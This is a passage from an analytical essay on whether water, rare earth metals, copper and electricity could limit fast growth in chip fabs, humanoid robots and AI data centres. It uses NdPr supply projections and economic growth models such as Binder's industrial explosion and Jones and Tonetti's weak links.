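TSMC's plans for Arizona have also grown since 2024, when a Phoenix official told Fortune (2024) that water was "not infinite", but that the city did not expect to reach a limit "based on the plans we've seen". By July 2026 the company had raised its planned investment in the state to $265 billion (Chen, 2026, *Arizona lures chip boom with three key advantages*). If the site had ten fabs as large as the first three, they would need about 14 million gallons a day from the city at the currently planned recycling rate, or 8 million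 at a rate of 85%. The city could probably supply that much, but it would need years of notice.

Chipmakers keep choosing dry places for reasons that have little to do with water. Barrett explains how tax breaks and cheap land drew the first companies to Arizona and Texas decades ago. Suppliers and skilled workers followed, which made the same places cheaper and less risky for the next fab. Because fabs are clustered, one drought can affect many of them at once. The danger is greater in Taiwan, because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips and a fab elsewhere would take many months to qualify as a replacement.

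Permits may slow new fabs more than drought does. To win environmental approval in Taiwan, TSMC promises to use reclaimed water, so it needs treatment plants as well as the fab. In its 2025 climate and nature report, TSMC warns that delays in obtaining renewable energy and reclaimed water "may hinder advanced process manufacturing". It ranks environmental commitments among its three largest climate-related risks, but estimates the potential cost of droughts at less than 1% of revenue. That estimate is reasonable if future droughts resemble the one in 2021, but would be far too low if a fab had to close for months.

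Lee Hong-yuan, a former Taiwanese interior minister, told The Japan Times that bureaucracy made it hard to build recycling plants and modernise pipelines. Meanwhile, Silicon Semiconductor's *Water usage in semiconductor manufacturing to double by 2035* forecasts rising demand across the whole industry. TSMC's tap water intake rose by 53% between 2021 and 2025, and at that rate it would double in less than seven years. Doubling intake in Hsinchu would take nearly 30% of today's regional supply unless the extra came from reclaimed water or seawater.

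Farmers and residents also have claims on the water. Farming uses about 70% of Arizona's water, according to 凤凰网's *耗水大户台积电没人骂，用水更少的AI数据中心为何惹毛美国人？* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Verge. The newsletter Water Agenda puts the technology sector's use at about 100,000 acre-feet, or 1.5% of the total. If farms used 1% less, they would free almost half as much water as the technology sector uses. But farmers may lack the pipes to deliver water where a fab needs it, or may refuse to sell, though Taiwan's growers had no choice.

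Residents' water bills are also rising. In Gilbert, near Phoenix, they have roughly doubled since 2024 as the town pays for new wells and a rebuilt treatment plant. Arizonans have so far directed most of their anger at data centres rather than fabs. If they turned against fabs, a city council could refuse a new one even if it had enough water to supply it. The likely harm from water is therefore a delay of a year or more to some new fabs, with a smaller chance that a severe drought interrupts existing ones.

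### Rare earth refining and robots

Few companies publish how much water rare earth refining takes, and a figure for one ore may not apply to another. Even at 1,000 cubic metres per tonne, a deliberately high assumption, the 57,500 tonnes of mined rare earths needed to supply NdPr for ten million robots would take about 58 million cubic metres of water. That is less than 40% of TSMC's intake, and the work could be spread over several river basins.

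Pollution is a more likely obstacle than the quantity of water. Thorium can slow permits for separation plants, refinery wastewater can contain acid and ammonium salts, and leaching clay deposits in the ground can contaminate nearby groundwater.

Data on robot factories are even scarcer. Assembling motors, gears and frames needs little water compared with making chips or refining metals. If each humanoid used chips from a tenth of a wafer (another assumption), making those chips would take about 1,000 litres of water. Chips for ten million robots would then add about 7% to TSMC's 2025 water intake. Making a robot's steel, aluminium and batteries may well take more water than making its chips, but that water would come from many places.

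### Cooling data centres

Data centres use water for cooling, but unlike fabs they can largely avoid using it on site. Evaporative cooling uses an industry average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, according to WRRC's *Water for Technology* (2026), a presentation from an Arizona water conference. At that rate, a 600-megawatt data centre at full power would use about 26 million litres a day. Project Blue, a data centre of that size planned near Tucson, would instead use air cooling and take 31 million gallons of groundwater a year, or about 320,000 litres a day. That is about one-eightieth of the evaporative figure and about a twentieth of what TSMC's first Phoenix fab needs from the city. Microsoft told the news site Grist that all its future Arizona data centres would use no water for cooling. The saving is smaller when water used by power plants is included, because air cooling takes more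 electricity, and *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) finds that power plants often consume more water than the data centres they supply. Chipmaking's share of AI's water footprint depends on what the estimate covers. Schön and colleagues report that the French company Mistral AI attributes only 5% of its water footprint to making hardware, while one large data-centre operator attributes more than 99% of its own to its supply chain.

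## Whether materials would stop very rapid automation

Dry rivers and slow permits could delay particular fabs, and missing licences could hold back particular robot makers. A broader worry is that AI could make these industries grow so fast that no mine or refinery could keep up. The argument runs as follows:

1. Robots and AI hardware multiply quickly, perhaps because robots help to build more robots.
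2. The material needed for each unit of useful work falls more slowly than the amount of work grows.
3. The supply of materials cannot grow fast enough to make up the difference.
4. Materials therefore set the speed of automation.

If the first three statements stay true for long enough, demand must reach the limit of supply. But that could take five years or fifty, and something else might run short first.

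### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, use the term "industrial explosion" for growth in which robot factories build more robot factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such growth could be. He combines the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another, with data on the buildings and machines each industry owns. He estimates that if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy cannot grow this fast because new factories need new workers, who cannot be produced the way machines can.

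The estimate assumes AI that can do any job a person can, including controlling a robot, at a competitive cost. Binder concedes that current systems are not close to that. Moorhouse interviewed him in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Someone who reposted the interview on an online forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is.

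Even with such AI, growth would start slowly. Few autonomous robots exist, and the machine tools for making them are scarce, so Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double for the first time. He expects robot production to rise faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Counterpoint's forecast implies that humanoid output will roughly triple in 2026 from 16,000, but tripling an output of 16 million would be much harder.

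High metal prices would not discourage robot buyers. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, so it earns about $5,000 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. The NdPr in a mid-range humanoid costs about $63 at 2025 prices. If that price rose a hundredfold, the robot would pay for its NdPr in about nine days of work. Robots would earn less as they became common, but at first only a physical shortage of metal would stop manufacturers from making them.

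### How much material each task takes

The material needed for a given amount of computing falls quickly. Litowitz and colleagues describe a new generation of Nvidia's AI chips arriving every two years, each with about five times the output of the last. If each chip took the same materials to make, the material needed for each answer from an AI model would fall by more than half every year. The real saving is smaller because newer processors tend to be larger and have more memory.

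Users may also ask for more as computing gets cheaper. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, modelled AI video services from 2026 to 2030. In their main scenario, the number of videos grows 12.8-fold, but the videos also become longer and sharper, so the number of processors and the mineral depletion from making the hardware both grow 44-fold. If the number, length and resolution of videos stayed at 2026 levels, the services would need only about half as many processors in 2030 as in 2026. Material per video rises in the main scenario, even though making the same video takes less material.

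Robots offer less room for saving materials. SMM's figures for Chinese industrial robots imply that magnet use per robot fell by about 5% in a year. But a robot that works 24 hours a day does three times as much work as one that runs for eight, with the same magnets, and better software could also make it faster. Binder also expects much of the robot workforce to consist of factory arms, self-driving excavators and arms on wheeled bases. A factory arm is bolted to the floor, so its maker could more easily use heavier motors without rare earths. The second step of the argument is therefore fairly convincing for humanoids and much less so for AI chips.

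### When humanoids would need all the NdPr

Suppose companies build 100,000 humanoids in one year, which could be 2027, and double their output every year after that. At 0.92 kilograms each, the first year's robots need 92 tonnes of NdPr. Suppose also that world supply starts at the 2024 figure of 87,000 tonnes and grows by 7% a year, about as fast as demand for magnet metals has grown since 2015. Demand from humanoids equals the whole supply after t years, when

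92 × 2^t = 87,000 × 1.07^t

t = ln(87,000 / 92) / ln(2 / 1.07) ≈ 11

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Years until humanoids need the available NdPr | Humanoids built that year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11.0 | 200 million |
| Half as much NdPr in each robot | 12.1 | 430 million |
| Supply grows by 14% a year | 12.2 | 470 million |
| Both of these changes | 13.4 | 1.1 billion |
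| Supply grows by 30% a year | 15.9 | 6 billion |
| Other industries keep 90% of the supply | 7.3 | 15 million |
| Robot output doubles only every two years | 24.6 | 500 million |

Halving the NdPr in each robot delays the limit by only 13 months, for the same reason that switching to ferrite gains little time. Doubling the growth rate of supply delays it by about 15 months. The speed of robot growth matters far more than either change. Still, by year 11 the industry would be making about twice as many humanoids a year as the world now makes cars.

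Binder's scenario could strain supply sooner, because robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years. Four years of 7% annual growth in NdPr supply would add 27,000 tonnes, enough for 29 million humanoids if no other industry used any of it. To build more than that, robot makers would have to take metal from carmakers and other users.

The number of working robots would keep growing after the limit is reached. At year 11, about 400 million humanoids would be in use. If each lasts seven years and output then grows only as fast as NdPr supply, about 1.8 billion would be in use seven years later. That is growth of 24% a year, which is still very fast but much slower than doubling every year.

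Mining and refining capacity would limit robot production long before the ore ran out. If NdPr makes up 16% of the world's 75 million tonnes of rare earth reserves, as in ore like Mountain Pass's, doubling humanoid production every year would use it up in about year 16. By then companies would be building more than 6 billion humanoids a year.

### Old predictions of running out

People have long argued over whether growth will run into a shortage of minerals. *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with the world's long-term problems, used a computer model of population, industry, pollution and resources. According to Litowitz and colleagues, it predicted that growing demand would exhaust key resources within decades. Murphy, a physicist, argues that the economy cannot grow forever. He thinks endless growth would require the price of a scarce resource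 to keep falling towards zero, which cannot happen because people will always need some physical resources. He may be right about the very long run, but his argument is of little use for predicting whether robot makers will run short of materials in the 2030s.

The 1980 bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich was a small test of such fears. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay if they cost less. The metals' combined real price fell by 36% (Pooley and Tupy, 2020, *Luck or insight?*), and Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07.

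Simon was partly lucky with the dates. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) tested the same metals over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the bets. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2021) puts Ehrlich's share of wins at 61.6%.

The outcome of Simon's bet changes over longer periods. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that, of the metals in the bet, only copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980. Simon would have lost on those two in 2024, compared with four in 2011 by Jeremy Grantham's count. If the bet had begun in 1900, Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start. Jacks, whose price data Kirchner uses, finds that real commodity prices in general have risen modestly since 1950, with long swings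 around the trend.

These results are good evidence that metals are not steadily running out. Metal use grew enormously during the twentieth century without driving prices ever higher. But the world's population grew by less than a fifth in the decade of the bet, while robots' demand for NdPr would grow about a thousandfold in a decade if it doubled every year. The bet was also about price, so Ehrlich could have won even if mines had produced more metal every year.

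Reassuring figures for copper have the same problem. Arndt and Philibert (2025) find that copper reserves and resources have kept growing and can support expected demand with only a small fall in ore quality, but they expect demand to grow about as fast as in recent decades. According to Colorado School of Mines' *John Tilton Distinguished Lecture* (2019), the copper in the earth's crust would last 120 million years at current rates of use, but only 27 years if use doubled every year.

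### Could AI speed up mining?

Binder expects mineral supply to expand with the rest of the automated economy. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so growth would slow little even if each tonne took ten times as much labour, energy and machinery to mine. The economy would then need roughly 9% more inputs in total. The summary of his interview with Moorhouse says that scarce raw materials are not "a hard barrier". He expects only oil to run truly short, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

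This is a good answer to the worry that minerals will cost too much, but a weaker one to the worry that new supply will take too long. The tables divide the whole economy into only 402 industries, so they combine rare earth separation with much larger activities. They can show that the economy could afford more separation plants, but not whether the plants would be ready in time.

AI could shorten some of the wait. It could search geological surveys for promising sites and choose where to drill next. It could simulate how an ore will behave in a separation plant, so that engineers need fewer trial runs. Robots could drill and build around the clock, and work in places too deep or dangerous for people. Delays from permits, local objections and the start-up of separation plants would be harder to shorten.

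Suppose a mine needs six years of exploration and testing, two years for permits and four years of construction. If AI and robots halved everything except the permits, the mine would open after seven years instead of twelve. That would be a great improvement by industry standards, but robot output that doubled every year would grow 128-fold in those seven years. Companies would have to start building mines long before the robots that needed the metal existed.

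In a fully automated economy, investors might fund new mines before the demand arrives. If they had watched robot output double for several years, they would have good reason to expect more growth, and the economy could afford to open many mines at once, even if some turned out to be unnecessary. Governments that wanted the growth might also issue permits faster. A mineral industry with projects ready can expand very quickly for a year, as lithium producers did in 2017.

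Adamas Intelligence is more doubtful. It expects robots to help miners reach new deposits, but says the extra supply would "pale in comparison" to what 10 billion humanoids would need by 2040. Supplying tens of millions of robots a year would be much easier. There is little direct evidence on how much AI speeds up mining or refining. Supply growth of 14% a year seems possible with advanced AI, but assuming 100% a year for a decade would be an unsupported guess.

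### Weak links

Many economists also expect scarce inputs to slow growth, but they are mostly thinking of human labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which production consists of many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. They call the tasks that act as bottlenecks "weak links". If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by

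(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ at 0.3. Infinitely productive software, about 2% of the economy, would then raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise it by less than 20%.

If automation continues as in the past, their model puts growth at only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would explode, but not until around 2060. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth can speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones allows, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest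 scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

Binder responds to the weak-links argument by arguing that workers can switch tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone else could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula, which leaves people in their existing jobs, gives only a 3.6-fold increase when machines do the other 19. Binder's argument is strong for labour but weaker for materials, because spare aluminium cannot be turned into neodymium the way an accountant can retrain to look after children. Robot makers can buy neodymium that would have gone to carmakers, but after that they need new supply or a different type of motor.

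However, a bottleneck in materials would slow growth less than a bottleneck in people. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get only 0.5% better at their tasks each year. If NdPr were the only limit on robots, output could still grow by 7% a year, and faster if designers used less NdPr in each robot.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider whether fixed resources could prevent "explosive growth", defined as more than 30% a year. They think widespread automation followed by such growth is about as likely as not by 2100. They first estimate a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would prevent it, based on the history of earlier accelerations, then lower that estimate after considering land, energy and capital. People have built on only about 1.5% of habitable land, and far more solar energy reaches the earth than people use, so the economy could grow at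 least a hundredfold before either ran out. They judge it "unlikely" that such limits would block explosive growth, but they do not examine metals separately.

Their model does give a way to test whether metals would limit growth. Growth can keep accelerating as long as a 1% increase in all the inputs that investment can expand raises output by at least about 0.68%. If a fixed supply of magnets accounts for 1% of costs, a 1% increase in the other inputs initially raises output by 0.99%. In the production function used earlier for scarce materials, this figure falls to 0.68% when magnets reach 32% of costs. That happens once output has grown 32-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, or 2.4-fold if it is 0.2, measured from the point when robot makers have taken all the magnets they can from other industries. Whether magnets could block explosive growth therefore depends mostly on how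 easily they can be replaced, which means how well ferrite and other motors work in robots.

Besiroglu also thinks people overstate the importance of intelligence alone. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, he compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

### Memory, packaging and power

Even if materials could not keep up with yearly doubling, they would set the speed only if nothing else ran short sooner, and for AI hardware several other things probably would. Akimitsu applies the concentration index to companies instead of countries. Leading-edge lithography machines score the maximum of 10,000 because a single firm makes them. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, scores 8,100, with one firm doing close to 90% of it. High-bandwidth memory, which has three suppliers, scores 4,174.

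These scores resemble those for refined minerals, but AI companies can gain less by outbidding other buyers. Chipmakers use under a tenth of the world's tungsten and could outbid toolmakers for more. AI processors already use most high-bandwidth memory, so AI companies can get much more only if the three suppliers expand. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

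According to the report, chip production is nevertheless unlikely to stop the largest AI models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues. One reason is that a leading company can take a larger share of the world's AI chips. The report cites an estimate that a single company holds 10% to 40% of those in data centres, so it could multiply its holding by 2.5 to 10 even if the total stayed the same. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the number of chips in the largest systems has grown 1.6-fold a year. Taking chips from others could sustain that rate for two to five years, but it would not increase the world's supply.

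*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also projects that the largest system in 2030 would need about 2 million chips, out of yearly production of between 7.4 million and 144 million. The materials for that many chips look manageable. At 160 litres of water each, making even 144 million processors would take 23 million cubic metres, about 15% of TSMC's 2025 intake, not counting the water used to make their memory.

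Copper is a bigger item, because data centres need it for power and cooling. Litowitz and colleagues put the amount at 27 to 66 tonnes per megawatt, so a 10-gigawatt complex would need 270,000 to 660,000 tonnes, or 1 to 2.4% of a year's world demand. They expect all data centres together to use about 4% of the world's copper in 2030. If mines could not keep up, data centres could buy some of the 96% that would otherwise go to other users.

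AI's use of electricity has less room to grow than humanoids' use of rare earths. AI used about 65 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024, or 1.6% of the country's electricity. The 100,000 humanoids in the earlier example would use about 0.1% of the world's NdPr. If both uses doubled every year and supply stayed the same, AI would need all of the country's electricity in about six years, and humanoids would need all of the world's NdPr about four years later.

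But electricity supply may also grow faster than NdPr supply. Binder expects electricity supply to double in about four years during an industrial explosion, while NdPr supply would take ten years to double at 7% annual growth. According to the safety report, energy is unlikely to prevent AI computing from growing before the end of the decade. The robots would need a moderate amount of power. A 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery lasts Tesla's Optimus about eight hours, so 400 million similar robots working continuously would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of what the United States now generates. Making the robots and running the AI that controls them would use additional electricity.

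AI can also improve without more hardware. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines scores for many models with the computing power used to train them, then estimates how much of the improvement came from algorithms and how much from computing power. If Kaplan is right, a shortage of chips or of the materials in them would slow AI less than the growth of data centres suggests. The shortage would still slow AI somewhat, since Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

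A software update can let every existing robot do a new job overnight, but each additional robot needs its own motors and the magnets inside them. A shortage of magnets could therefore leave the world with very capable AI and too few robots for it to control.
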